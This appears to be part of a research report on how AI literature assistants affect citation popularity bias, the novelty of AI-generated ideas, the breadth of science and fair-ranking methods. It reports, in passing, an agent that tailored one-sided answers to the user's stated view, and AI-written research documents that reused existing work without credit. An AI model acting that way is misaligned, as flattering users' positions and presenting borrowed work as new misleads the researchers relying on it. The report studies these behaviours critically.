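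Many of the questions also took a side. One asked why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, which invites reasons for that view. In one example from Venkit and colleagues, GPT-5's agent gave opposite one-sided answers when they worded the same debate in opposite ways. Its answers followed the user's position rather than the accepted view. An assistant might therefore report a dissenting finding if the user already believes it and omit it if the user believes the opposite. An audit would have to use neutral wording to test whether assistants neglect dissent as such.

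The questions mostly concern public policy, and the products have changed since 2025. The results suggest that an agent can search widely and still omit one side, but they are weaker evidence of how often current assistants omit dissenting scientific findings.

### Why working tools look less biased than laboratory tests

The laboratory results and the audits conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly measure different things. When GPT-4o recalled references from memory, over 60% of the references that existed were among the 1% most cited in their field and year. The 10.4% in Ai2's analysis is not comparable, because its top 1% is the papers that Asta itself cited most often.

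Search is the most likely reason for the real difference. It can supply passages from papers that a language model would never have recalled, such as Asta's 28 references with no citations. The labels that swayed models in the list-selection experiments also have little opportunity to affect Asta.

Kirsten and colleagues provide some evidence for this from two versions of GPT-4o. On trending topics, the version that always searched covered 72% of the relevant concepts, while the version with optional search covered 51%. Shortly after the boxer Ricky Hatton died, the second version described him as alive in one answer.

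These findings don't show that other assistants treat popular and less popular papers as evenly as Asta does. The prompt for the agent in *SPAR* asks for prestigious papers, which is closer to the conditions in which laboratory tests found bias.

### What a decisive audit would need

A decisive audit would start with neutrally worded questions from many fields. For each question, experts would rate the available papers for relevance and quality without seeing their authors, journals or citation counts. The auditors could then pair each famous paper with an obscure one that had the same ratings and compare how often the assistant cited each. They would need separate pairs for new, minority and dissenting findings. Human reviewers who answered the same questions would provide a second baseline.

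Such an audit would need far more than ten questions. Suppose an assistant cites 30% of the famous papers and 25% of equally good obscure ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual significance level, the auditors would need about 1,250 papers of each kind. A gap of 40% to 20% would need only about 80 of each. Both numbers would be higher in practice, because citing one paper leaves less room in the report for others that answer the same question. The auditors would also have to repeat each question to separate a stable preference from random variation.

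Asta is the easiest assistant to audit for popularity bias. Ai2's *Asta AI Citation Logs* (2025) give only totals for each paper, but Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026) announced the release of 258,935 real queries. The data include the papers reports cited, the results Asta's paper-finding tool showed and the links users clicked. Auditors could compare the citations with expert ratings, then check whether users opened the obscure papers or only the famous ones.

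Ai2 has also released the code for Asta's report writer. Researchers could run the same questions with and without the step that adds papers cited in the quotes, and measure how much that step favours classic papers. With a closed commercial assistant, auditors could detect a bias in the final references but would struggle to find its cause.

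## Experiments on the novelty of AI-generated research ideas

Researchers also ask assistants what to study next. An assistant can answer by retrieving papers on a topic and giving them to a language model as inspiration. It may then search again to check whether anyone has already published the model's ideas. Popularity bias in the first search might lead different researchers to the same few kinds of ideas, and an old idea could look new if the second search misses an obscure paper.

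Few experiments vary only the papers given to a model, and none seems to have directly compared famous papers with deliberately chosen obscure ones.

### How researchers score novelty

According to *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), an idea can be novel because it contains something previously unknown, combines known elements in a new way or applies them to a new context. Each common measure of novelty captures only part of this.

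Experts often disagree when they rate the novelty of ideas, and a reviewer who has never seen an obscure earlier paper may rate a copy of its idea as new. Using language models is cheaper, but their scores can match human scores poorly. On a benchmark of 277 ideas, novelty scores from GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent model, had a correlation of only 0.17 with the reference scores.

Software can also measure the distance between an idea's embedding and those of earlier papers, usually as 1 minus their similarity. This distance may be large for an old idea described in unusual words, and small for an idea that makes an important change to one assumption. The average distance between ideas in a batch, or the share left after removing near-duplicates, measures the batch's variety, though a varied batch can still consist entirely of old ideas.

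Checking an idea for copying involves searching for a specific source. Finding one shows that the idea is not new, but a failed search does not establish novelty because it may have missed the source.

### Early experiments

In *SciMON*, Wang, Downey and colleagues (2023) built a system that revised ideas to differ from earlier work. GPT-4 proposed a solution to a problem taken from a language-processing paper, and the system retrieved the 20 most similar ideas from older papers. It then showed GPT-4 any with a similarity above 0.6 and asked for something significantly different. After one round, raters found 89% of the revised ideas substantially different from the originals but only 56% more novel. The model often combined popular concepts, as in "Dynamic Syntax-Aware Graph Fusion Networks". In a separate comparison without these revisions, raters judged the idea in the source paper significantly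 more novel and technical than the generated one 85% of the time.

AI ideas did better in a larger study. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, collected one idea each from 49 researchers and had an assistant built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate ideas on the same topics. Seventy-nine experts reviewed the ideas without knowing their origin. On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. But 37 of the 49 researchers had thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it only in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed widely. When the team split them into two groups, the groups agreed only 56% of the time on which ideas were among the best and which were among the worst, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

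The assistant generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 remained after the team removed near-duplicates. Many ideas were repeated even though each prompt included ten papers picked at random from the assistant's top-ranked ones, along with the titles of earlier ideas to avoid. The experts did not compare ideas generated with and without retrieved papers, so their ratings can't show whether the papers helped.

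In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 experts each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. When reviewers scored the finished projects, the human ideas scored higher than the AI ideas on many measures. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that novelty ratings fell between the written proposal and the finished project by 1.05 points for the AI ideas and by 0.01 for the human ones.

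In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents instead of rating their novelty. The experts found that 24% either paraphrased existing work or borrowed significantly from it, without acknowledging the source. Automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate at catching ideas that a model had deliberately plagiarised.

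### Retrieved papers as inspiration

The most direct test of retrieval is *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had ten models generate a total of 45,000 ideas on 15 machine-learning topics. Each model received either the topic alone or the topic with the titles and abstracts of eight papers. The researchers chose the papers in five ways, including by similarity to the topic, by citation count and by following the references of a central paper. They assembled ten sets of papers for each method and topic, and each model produced five ideas per set.

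The main comparison used four models from 2025. Ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas produced without papers. But when the team pooled ideas from different sets, four of the five methods gave 10.2% to 18.1% more variety than using no papers, and the fifth made almost no difference.

Three commercial models showed the same pattern. The table gives the average distance between their ideas when the papers came from the most-cited list. Higher numbers mean more variety.

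| Model | No papers | Same eight papers | Ten different sets, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.273 | 0.229 | 0.339 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.314 | 0.261 | 0.398 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.347 | 0.279 | 0.378 |

An assistant that showed everyone the same papers on a topic would therefore probably narrow the range of ideas across its users, while showing different papers to different users could broaden it.

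The most-cited papers did not seem to anchor ideas more than other papers. Ideas generated from them were the most varied in ten of the 15 topics, and were further from the supplied papers than under any other method. However, this is weak evidence about famous papers. Every paper in the collection first appeared between January and July 2026, so the most cited were recent papers, not classics that the models knew from training. The citation method also picked its top 100 from 2,000 papers on each topic, while the similarity method used the 100 closest to the topic, so the most-cited papers may simply have covered a wider range of subjects.

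Retrieval had little effect on the average novelty of individual ideas, as scored by a model that compared them with papers it found on the web. This comparison covered only one idea for each combination of model, topic and method, so it could have missed a small effect.

The order of the papers influenced the ideas. The researchers removed one paper at a time and measured how much this changed the model's word-by-word predictions of an idea it had already written. Even after they shuffled the papers, the one at the top of the list accounted for 22% to 35% of the measured influence, depending on the model, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. A search engine that lists famous papers first could therefore give them extra influence over new ideas, even without showing the model any citation counts.

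The benefit of retrieval also depends on the model. The team compared the 2025 and 2026 versions of four open model families. Retrieval slightly increased the variety of ideas in the older versions and slightly reduced it in the newer ones, mainly because the newer models produced more varied ideas when given no papers. Its average effect on idea quality changed from slightly negative to slightly positive.

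### Distant fields and wider searches

Papers from other fields might give a model less obvious ideas. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao et al., 2026) tested this with a system that looks for methods that have solved similar problems. The study compared a version that searched only the problem's own field with one that searched other fields, and a language model scored the resulting proposals. When the system searched other fields, the proposals' novelty within the problem's own field rose from 36.3% to 67.0%, but their novelty relative to all the literature rose by only 5.3 percentage points. On a stricter measure, which compared each proposal with solutions that a model could derive from closely related work, the score rose only from 33.5% to 35.7%.

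Most of the gain therefore seems to come from applying known methods in fields that had not used them. This can be valuable, and it counts as novelty under the broader definitions, but it doesn't show that the system invented new methods.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) also compared near and distant fields. Its system combined a researcher's own recent work with a highly cited paper from the same department or a different one. Because every paper used for inspiration was highly cited, the design can't isolate the effect of popularity.

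Searching for more papers appears to move ideas further from their starting point. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) reports on 219,655 generated ideas in 12 fields, each starting from five papers. The ideas' average distance from those papers was 0.265 for the one system that could not search and between 0.313 and 0.382 for the four that could. The systems also planned and revised their ideas differently, so search may not explain the whole gap.

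Search had less effect on the variety of ideas. Within a research area, the average distance between ideas was 0.546 for the system without search and 0.541 to 0.570 for the systems with search. Human-written papers in the same areas averaged 0.599.

Later human papers that cited at least one of the starting papers were also further from them, at a distance of 0.410. That comparison probably understates the relative novelty of the models' ideas, because a paper may cite an earlier one in passing while studying something else. Ideas written to a common template may also have similar embeddings partly because of their style, which would make the models' ideas look less varied than they are.

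How a model uses the papers it retrieves may affect novelty as much as which papers it retrieves. In *Agentic-Ideation* (2026), removing the search tool gave the lowest overall scores, but removing a tool that looks for gaps in existing research reduced novelty most.

### When a search misses the earlier paper

Without search, a model can badly overestimate an idea's novelty. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), an AI research system assessed ideas that were already available online. Their average novelty score was 6.14 ("very likely novel") without web search and 2.38 with it.

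Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested how novelty checks perform when a search that otherwise works misses the crucial paper. They had a language model rewrite 95 published papers as 380 new-looking proposals, then ran several novelty checks on each proposal. Each check compared the proposal with up to 20 papers, once with the original paper among them and once without it. The team also tested the checks on 400 AI-generated ideas that were absent from the earlier literature but that researchers later published, at least in part.

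| Novelty check | Copies rejected with the original available | Copies rejected with the original missing | New ideas wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | 100% | 24% | 52% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 4% |
| Filter from Si and colleagues | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| ClaimNov (the team's own) | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

The filter from the 2024 study caught every copy only because it rejected nearly everything. CoI-Agent and ClaimNov were much more accurate, but they accepted more than 90% of the copies as novel when the original was missing from the papers they received. Nothing in those papers showed that the idea was old, so these errors don't reflect a flaw in their reasoning. The accuracy of a novelty check therefore depends heavily on the search that supplies its papers.

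If *s* is the chance that the search finds the original, then

P(copy passes) = *s* × P(passes | original found) + (1 − *s*) × P(passes | original missed)

Suppose, for illustration, that a search finds a famous original 95% of the time and an obscure one half the time. With CoI-Agent's rates, about 8% of copies of the famous paper would pass, and nearly half of the copies of the obscure one. The experiment gave each check a fixed list of papers, so it didn't measure how often a real search would miss the original.

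A real search has far more papers to cover. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) says an idea has hundreds of millions of potential matches, so its checker first selects the most relevant ones. The retrieval experiments showed that some search engines also tend to miss rare subjects. If an assistant missed an obscure old paper, it could present the paper's argument as a new discovery, and a research team might spend months repeating the work.

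Some systems try to prevent this by making the check more sceptical. *pAI/MSc* (2026) describes a literature agent that assumes the central claim is already known and looks for proof by using several search services and following citations. This may find papers that a quick search would miss. *ScholarStack* (2026) treats its results more cautiously, as limited to the papers it examined and not as proof that an idea is new to science.

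### Original results and breadth

AI systems have also begun to produce original results, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues cite several that look like genuine discoveries. These results show that AI can go beyond the literature it has read, but they are weak evidence that it explores a wide range of topics. Solving a famous open problem takes original work, but people chose the problem long ago and it already gets plenty of attention. Similarly, about 90% of the ideas that Tang and Yang studied included a method absent from the five starting papers, but only 10.5% included a new research question.

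Original methods are also uncommon when a task doesn't require them. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions that agents produced for AI research and development tasks. Most of them combined established techniques, and only three (1.2%) still counted as novel after manual review. The tasks rewarded performance, so agents had little reason to try something unusual if a standard method scored well.

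A good literature search doesn't guarantee broad exploration either. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents tried to answer open research questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers were impressed by the agents' literature review. The agents produced some interesting minor findings, but they settled on unpromising approaches too quickly, even though their instructions set aside time for exploration.

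## What publication records show about AI use and the breadth of science

Records of what people publish, read and cite are better evidence than experiments of whether science has narrowed as scientists have taken up AI. Experiments can only show how an assistant might narrow what researchers read or propose.

Two of the largest studies of publication records appeared within weeks of each other and seem to disagree. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, found that scientists who use AI do well individually but that their papers together cover a narrower range of topics. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found that people read and cited newer and less famous work after they started using language models, and concluded that AI broadens the search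 for knowledge.

### AI as a research method

Hao and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers mostly develop AI methods instead of applying them.

The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether it used AI. The first training examples came from eight well-known AI journals and conferences. The researchers then used the model's results to find other venues that mostly publish AI work, and trained it again on papers from those. The retrained model labelled 310,957 papers, 0.75% of the total, as using AI.

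The model scored 0.875 against experts' labels for 1,320 papers, on a scale where 1 means no missed papers and no false alarms. One of its mistakes was a geology paper about "deep" uncertainty. AI papers are so rare that if the model wrongly labelled one ordinary paper in 400, about a third of the papers it labelled as AI would be mistakes. Such errors would probably make AI papers and other papers look more alike, so they are more likely to hide a difference than to create one.

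Most of the AI in this study is unrelated to searching the literature. The most common methods over the whole period included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which are often used on images. A team that trained a network to find tumours in scans would count as using AI, but a team that asked an assistant for relevant papers would count only if its own paper's title or abstract mentioned doing so.

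The scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as the others and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.33 years on average to lead a project, compared with 8.70 for the rest. The team treated a paper's last author as its leader. But anyone with at least one AI paper counted as a user, so people who published more had more chances to qualify. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, 31% of scientists with 50 papers would be users, but only 4% of those with five.

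Hao and colleagues also made a fairer comparison between scientists who began using AI in their third year and scientists with similar early records who never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users received 24% more citations a year and published 10% more papers. These gaps are far smaller than those in the original comparison, and other differences between the groups could still explain part of them.

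### Measuring the range of topics

To measure breadth, the team turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers, which gives the paper a position in space. The "knowledge extent" of a batch of papers is the distance from the batch's average position to the paper furthest from it:

knowledge extent = max ‖*pᵢ* − *c*‖

Here *pᵢ* is the position of paper *i* and *c* is the average position. Larger batches are likely to contain more outliers, so the team drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from each field, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. Their extent was smaller in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

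The calculation compares two groups of papers, not science before and after AI, so it does not establish the claim in the paper's abstract that AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study. A cluster of AI papers on heart scans, for example, does not remove anything from the rest of cardiology. Science as a whole would narrow only if scientists wrote those papers instead of others on more unusual topics.

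A single distant paper also determines the extent of each batch. Repeating the draw makes the median more stable, and AI papers were less evenly spread through the space, so the result doesn't depend only on outliers. A more serious problem is that papers selected for using AI share vocabulary. Two abstracts that mention neural networks and training data may have similar embeddings even if one is about earthquakes and the other about minerals. Papers that share any other method might look narrow for the same reason. The team compared AI with nanotechnology on citations, and a similar comparison on breadth would help show whether AI is unusual.

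For this report, the reasons for the clustering matter more than its exact size. Hao and colleagues found that how much researchers used AI in a topic had almost no correlation with funding priorities or with how often other papers on that topic had been cited. AI use did correlate with the availability of data, measured by how often a topic's papers mentioned data. That correlation rose from 0.24 in the period up to 2014 to 0.43 from 2023 onward.

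AI research therefore seems to concentrate on topics with plentiful data rather than topics with famous papers. This is different from popularity bias, so an assistant that treated famous and obscure papers equally would not prevent it. Data are probably not the whole explanation, though, since AI papers still covered a narrower range when the team compared topics with similar amounts of data.

### Whether later papers build on each other

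Hao and colleagues also measured "follow-on engagement", which is how often papers that cite the same work cite each other. If *n* papers cite a work and there are *k* citations among them,

engagement = *k* / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

If ten papers cite the same paper, they form 45 pairs, so nine citations among them would give an engagement of 20%. Engagement was 22% lower for AI papers than for others. The team calls this "lonely crowds", in which many researchers gather around a popular paper without building on each other's work.

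A less worrying explanation is that many AI papers offer a tool that people in unrelated specialities can use. A cardiologist and a botanist who use the same image-recognition method have no reason to cite each other. The team also found that, on average, the papers citing an AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than those citing a non-AI paper, which fits this explanation.

The team's evidence of duplicated research is weak. Among pairs of papers citing the same work, the pairs most similar in content did not cite each other. But pairs without a citation between them were about ten times as common as pairs with one, so the most similar pairs were more likely to be among them.

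Citations to AI papers were also more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754, compared with 0.690 for other papers. The coefficient is 0 when every paper gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single paper gets them all. AI papers also scored lower on disruption, the citation measure that Chu and Evans used for large fields. However, across 252 subfields, the range of topics had almost no correlation with disruption, so a narrower range is not in itself evidence of less novelty.

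Hao and colleagues repeated most of the analysis on 4.8 million papers published since 2023 to check whether their findings held in the period of language models. The results pointed in the same direction, but the team says they may be less significant and calls them a starting point for later research. The period was too short to repeat the career analysis. The newer sample also does not isolate the effect of research assistants, because its AI papers still include older machine-learning methods and miss most uses of AI for finding literature.

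### What people read after Bing Chat

Kusumegi and colleagues came closer to studying assistants by examining which arXiv papers people opened after coming from Bing or Google. They could do this because arXiv records which website sends each visitor. Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which combined web search with GPT-4, on 7 February 2023, and the data covered 246 million visits in the first 25 weeks of that year. The analysis left out papers about AI.

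The team used a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in one group and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period:

effect = (Bing after − Bing before) − (Google after − Google before)

Suppose the papers that Bing users opened had a median age of 6.00 years before the launch and 5.90 after it, while the median for Google users rose from 6.00 to 6.08. The effect would be −0.10 − 0.08, or −0.18 years. Subtracting Google's change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the start of a university term. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without Bing Chat. Only about five weeks of data are from before the launch, so they provide a limited check of that assumption.

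The estimate was −0.18 years, or about two months. Bing users opened books and book chapters 26.3% more often than expected, and the papers they opened had fewer citations. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that a language model can find material buried in long texts.

The logs do not show whether a visit from Bing came through the chat or through ordinary search results. The team therefore considers its estimates conservative, because ordinary searches would dilute any effect of the chat. But dilution also makes the result for books harder to believe. If one Bing visit in ten came from the chat and behavior in the other nine did not change, chat users would have had to open books at about 3.6 times the usual rate. That is possible, but another change among Bing's users could also have contributed. The logs also identify browser sessions rather than people, so some visitors may not have been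 researchers.

### What authors cited after taking up language models

To study which papers researchers used as well as read, the team also examined 101.6 million citations in preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science). It identified language-model use from the wording of abstracts. It measured how often each word appeared in abstracts from before ChatGPT and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of those abstracts, then used these frequencies to estimate what share of a new abstract's sentences a model had altered. The team classified a paper as AI-assisted if the share was above 10%, and counted its authors as adopters from then on.

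Another difference-in-differences analysis compared changes in the adopters' references with changes in the references of authors who showed no sign of using a language model. The adopters cited 11.9% more books, and their references were 0.379 years newer and had 2.34% lower citation impact, a measure based on the logarithm of each reference's citation count. The author version of Kusumegi and colleagues' paper gives separate results for each collection.

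| Collection | Citations to books | Median age of references | Citation impact of references |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 14.1% more | 0.436 years younger | 4.29% lower |
| bioRxiv | 7.8% more | 0.222 years younger | 0.80% lower |
| SSRN | 2.5% more (not significant) | 0.422 years younger | 0.92% lower (not significant) |

The age result is the most consistent, but it could have causes other than better search. Adopters also posted 36% more papers on arXiv and 60% more on SSRN. If a language model helps someone finish a paper four months sooner, the references will be about four months younger when the paper appears, even if the author found them in the usual way.

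The adopters' references may have fewer citations largely because they are younger. The team counted all citations received by July 2024 and did not adjust for a paper's age in this analysis. If a typical reference is eight years old and has gained citations at a steady rate, making it 0.379 years younger would cut its total by nearly 5%, about twice the reported drop. The adopters' references might therefore be as highly cited for their age as before, or even slightly more so. The same problem affects the finding that Bing users opened less cited papers.

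Self-selection is another limitation. Comparing each author with themselves controls for lasting differences such as field or native language, but not for changes that coincide with adoption. A researcher might start using ChatGPT when moving into a newer subject, whose literature is younger anyway. The author version states that "we do not provide causal identification".

The method also misses authors who edit a model's text heavily, and it can't tell which co-author used the model. It detects help with writing, not with finding papers, so someone may have polished an abstract with ChatGPT but found every reference through Google Scholar. When the team checked the method against GPTZero, a commercial detector, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.64.

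### How both findings can be true

The two studies can both be right, mainly because they examined different uses of AI and measured different outcomes. Hao and colleagues mostly studied machine learning as a research method over several decades and measured the topics of the resulting papers. Kusumegi and colleagues studied chatbots and AI-assisted writing in 2023 and 2024 and measured what people read and cited. A biologist could read more widely with a chatbot's help and still choose a topic because it has a large dataset.

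The two studies also measured breadth at different levels, with Hao and colleagues looking at groups of papers and Kusumegi and colleagues averaging over individual users and authors. Kusumegi and colleagues describe the reading and citing as more diverse because it included more books, newer papers and less-cited papers. None of these measures captures aggregate diversity, the variety across everyone's reading. That variety could fall if different models' shared preferences led adopters to the same new papers.

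A single change could produce both findings. Suppose ten sleep researchers each study a different problem, such as insomnia in shift workers or phone use among teenagers. Seven of them then switch to predicting sleep quality from smartwatch data. The literature on smartwatches is new, so their references become younger and less cited, which counts as broader reading by one team's measures. The group also now studies four problems instead of ten, so the other team's measures would show a narrower field.

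Neither team tested this explanation. Testing it would require measuring the range of topics and the number of different papers cited across all the adopters in Kusumegi and colleagues' data, then doing the same for the other authors. The earlier dispute over online journals, which began with a study by Hao's co-author James Evans, also arose partly because the two sides measured different things.

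### Why authors' references differ from a model's

In a laboratory test by Algaba and colleagues, GPT-4o strongly favoured highly cited papers when it suggested references from memory. In publication records, however, researchers who used language models did not start citing this way.

One likely reason is that few of their references came from language models. Kusumegi and colleagues think that these models had probably affected writing more than any other part of research by then. If a model had supplied one reference in 50, and each of those had five times as many citations as the paper it replaced, the geometric mean of the citation counts would have risen by only about 3%. The drop caused by younger references could hide an increase of that size.

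The effect would be much larger if the model chose more of the references. If it chose half of them, the typical count would more than double. The citation data end in June 2024, before deep research agents became available, so they can't show what happens when an assistant assembles most of a bibliography. Ai2's comparison of Asta with human authors suggests that an agent that searches may also favor famous papers less than a model working from memory does.

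### Whether more AI means more inequality

Jefferson Pooley of the University of Pennsylvania expects AI tools to strengthen the Matthew effect. In *The Matthew effect in AI summary*, a post on the blog LSE Impact, he notes that these tools summarise and rank more information than anyone can read. The literature they learn from already reflects unequal attention. According to Feedbagel's *AI research tools risk entrenching academic biases through the Matthew effect*, which quotes the post's introduction, Pooley argues that the tools will "smuggle these biases back" into new academic hierarchies and that auditing them will become harder.

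The tests of models' memory support the first part of this argument, though search can offset some of the bias. Pooley's point about auditing is harder to answer, because a summary usually doesn't list what it left out, whereas someone scrolling through search results can see what ranked lower.

Pooley argues in *Large Language Publishing* that large publishers, led by Elsevier, have spent about a decade turning scholars' work and behaviour into data products, and now want to use AI to profit from their proprietary text. Outside researchers would probably find such products harder to examine than Asta.

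*The Matthew Effect at Scale* (2026) argues that AI could increase inequality even if its search results were fair. AI makes papers easier to write, so researchers write more of them, but readers have no more time. Readers may therefore rely more on names they already know, which would concentrate the gains in reputation among established scholars.

Kusumegi and colleagues found that output rose among researchers who adopted AI in all three collections, and that good writing became a less useful sign of good research. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of reaching a journal or conference among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The team warns that editors and reviewers may respond by giving more weight to authors' reputations and institutions.

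But output grew more among researchers who started with fewer advantages. On bioRxiv, it rose by 89% among adopters with Asian names at Asian institutions and by 40% among those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Less experienced researchers also gained slightly more than experienced ones, although the sample excluded newcomers because it only included people who had posted at least four preprints before ChatGPT was released.

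*Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI?* (Khan, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 230,000 computer science articles from 2021 to 2025 to examine how AI-assisted writing affects the visibility of researchers in different regions.

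## Ranking methods that limit popularity bias, and how well they work

Developers can try to reduce popularity bias before publication records show how serious it is. Much of the bias remains when they tell a language model to ignore prestige or combine several models, and both methods work only on results the search has already returned. Other methods change the ranking itself. Researchers designed most of these for people who read search results, and have only recently begun testing them in assistants.

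### How position turns into exposure

An item's exposure is the attention it can expect from its place in a ranking. People look at the top of a list far more than the bottom, and a common formula for this is

exposure at position *j* = 1/log₂(1 + *j*)

The first item in a ranking gets an exposure of 1, the second 0.63 and the tenth 0.29. Suppose a search finds five papers on phones and sleep, with relevance scores from 0.80 down to 0.76. If the search engine always lists them from most to least relevant, the first paper gets 2.6 times as much exposure as the last, although it is only 5% more relevant.

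The engine could instead rotate the papers so that each one takes each place once in every five searches. Ordering them randomly for each search would give the same average exposure in the long run. After 100 random orders, a paper's average exposure would usually be within about 0.04 of its long-run average.

| Relevance | Person reads, fixed order | Person reads, rotated order | Assistant reads top three, fixed order | Assistant reads top three, rotated order |
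|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.60 |

Rotation costs the reader very little here. If each paper's relevance counts in proportion to its exposure, the total falls by 0.6%.

The last two columns show why position matters more in an assistant. *Towards Fair RAG* (Kim and Diaz, 2025), where RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation, assumes that a language model gives full exposure to every document above the cut-off and none to those below it. A person might scroll down to the fourth paper, but the model never receives it. Asta passes 50 passages to its model. By the formula for human readers, the 50th and 51st would get almost identical exposure (0.176 and 0.175), but Asta's model reads only the 50th. If the order is fixed, the same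 paper is left out every time someone asks the question.

### Sharing exposure according to merit

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, proposed that exposure should be proportional to merit:

exposure of A / merit of A = exposure of B / merit of B

In the example above, with relevance as the measure of merit, the five papers would get exposure of between 0.57 and 0.60. No fixed order can achieve this, so the method works out how often each item should appear in each position, finds a mixture of orders that produces those frequencies, and randomly draws one order for each search. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same list. That would suit researchers, who need to reproduce their searches.

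They applied the rule to groups of items as well as single ones. In one example, three male job applicants have relevance scores just above those of three female applicants, with an average gap of 0.03. Ranking by relevance gives the women 45% less exposure by the formula above (the paper puts the gap at 30%). Giving both groups equal average exposure lowered the quality of the ranking by only 0.4%. But equal exposure ignores relevance, so it would produce the same ranking even if the women's scores were close to zero, and about every second result would then be nearly useless. Making exposure proportional to relevance avoids this problem.

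Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply a similar rule to single items and add up the results over many searches. If *Aᵢ* is the total attention that item *i* has received and *Rᵢ* is its total relevance, both on the same scale, then

unfairness = |*A₁* − *R₁*| + |*A₂* − *R₂*| + …

Suppose a search returns two equally relevant papers. The paper ranked first gets 61% of the attention and the other gets 39%, while each deserves 50%, so the unfairness after one search is about 0.23. If the papers swap places in the next search, the total returns to zero. The system keeps a running total of this unfairness and reorders each new list to reduce it, while keeping the loss in quality within a set limit.

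Adding up over different questions can misfire. A paper on caffeine that got too little attention in searches about caffeine could collect what it is owed in searches about phones. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, therefore apply the principle to each question separately. Two items with the same relevance grade should have the same exposure on average whenever someone asks that question. The target comes from an ideal search engine that always puts more relevant items first and shuffles those with equal grades. If *ε* lists the exposure each item actually gets and *ε\** lists the target, the error is

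‖*ε* − *ε\**‖² = ‖*ε*‖² − 2*ε*·*ε\** + ‖*ε\**‖²

The first term, called disparity, grows as exposure becomes concentrated on a few items. The second measures how much exposure goes to relevant items, and the third is constant for a given question. If the five papers in the example all have the same grade, the fixed order gives 1.98 − 3.48 + 1.74, an error of 0.24, and a random order gives zero. Shuffling the entire database would also minimise disparity, but relevant papers would get little exposure, so a low error requires both low disparity and high exposure for relevant papers.

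These rules equalise exposure, but exposed items are not always read. *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) shows that a ranking can give every item exposure in proportion to its merit and still leave some items much worse off than they would be in another item's place. It proposes judging fairness by the ranking's effect on each item, such as its expected number of clicks.

### Correcting the data behind a ranking

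The methods above take relevance scores as given. If a search engine learns those scores from clicks or citations, the scores may already favour papers that people saw more often. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing each click by the chance that the user saw the item at all:

corrected clicks = clicks / P(seen)

Suppose 80% of users look at the first result and 10% look at the tenth. If the first gets 400 clicks and the tenth gets 50, the first seems eight times as appealing. Dividing each count by the share of users who looked at that result corrects for position and gives 500 for both. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) used this idea to train a ranking model, and reports that it substantially improved a working search engine. Semantic Scholar's 2020 ranking model also corrected for position, and the correction for one-sided searches described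 earlier uses the same principle.

The method works poorly for papers that few or no users see. If only one user in a thousand sees a paper, a single accidental click counts as a thousand clicks, and a paper nobody has seen has no clicks to correct. The method also needs an accurate estimate of each paper's chance of being seen. Färber and colleagues point out that for scholarly papers this chance depends on popularity, open access and earlier recommendations as well as position. Most papers also have too little click data to estimate it well.

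*Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021) applies the weighting to citations. Authors can cite only papers they have come across, so a model trained on reference lists will underrate equally relevant papers that few people see. In a simplified model, the study proves that the resulting feedback loop grows fastest for the least visible papers and that the correction weakens it. Nobody records which papers an author has seen, so the researchers simulated this to test the method.

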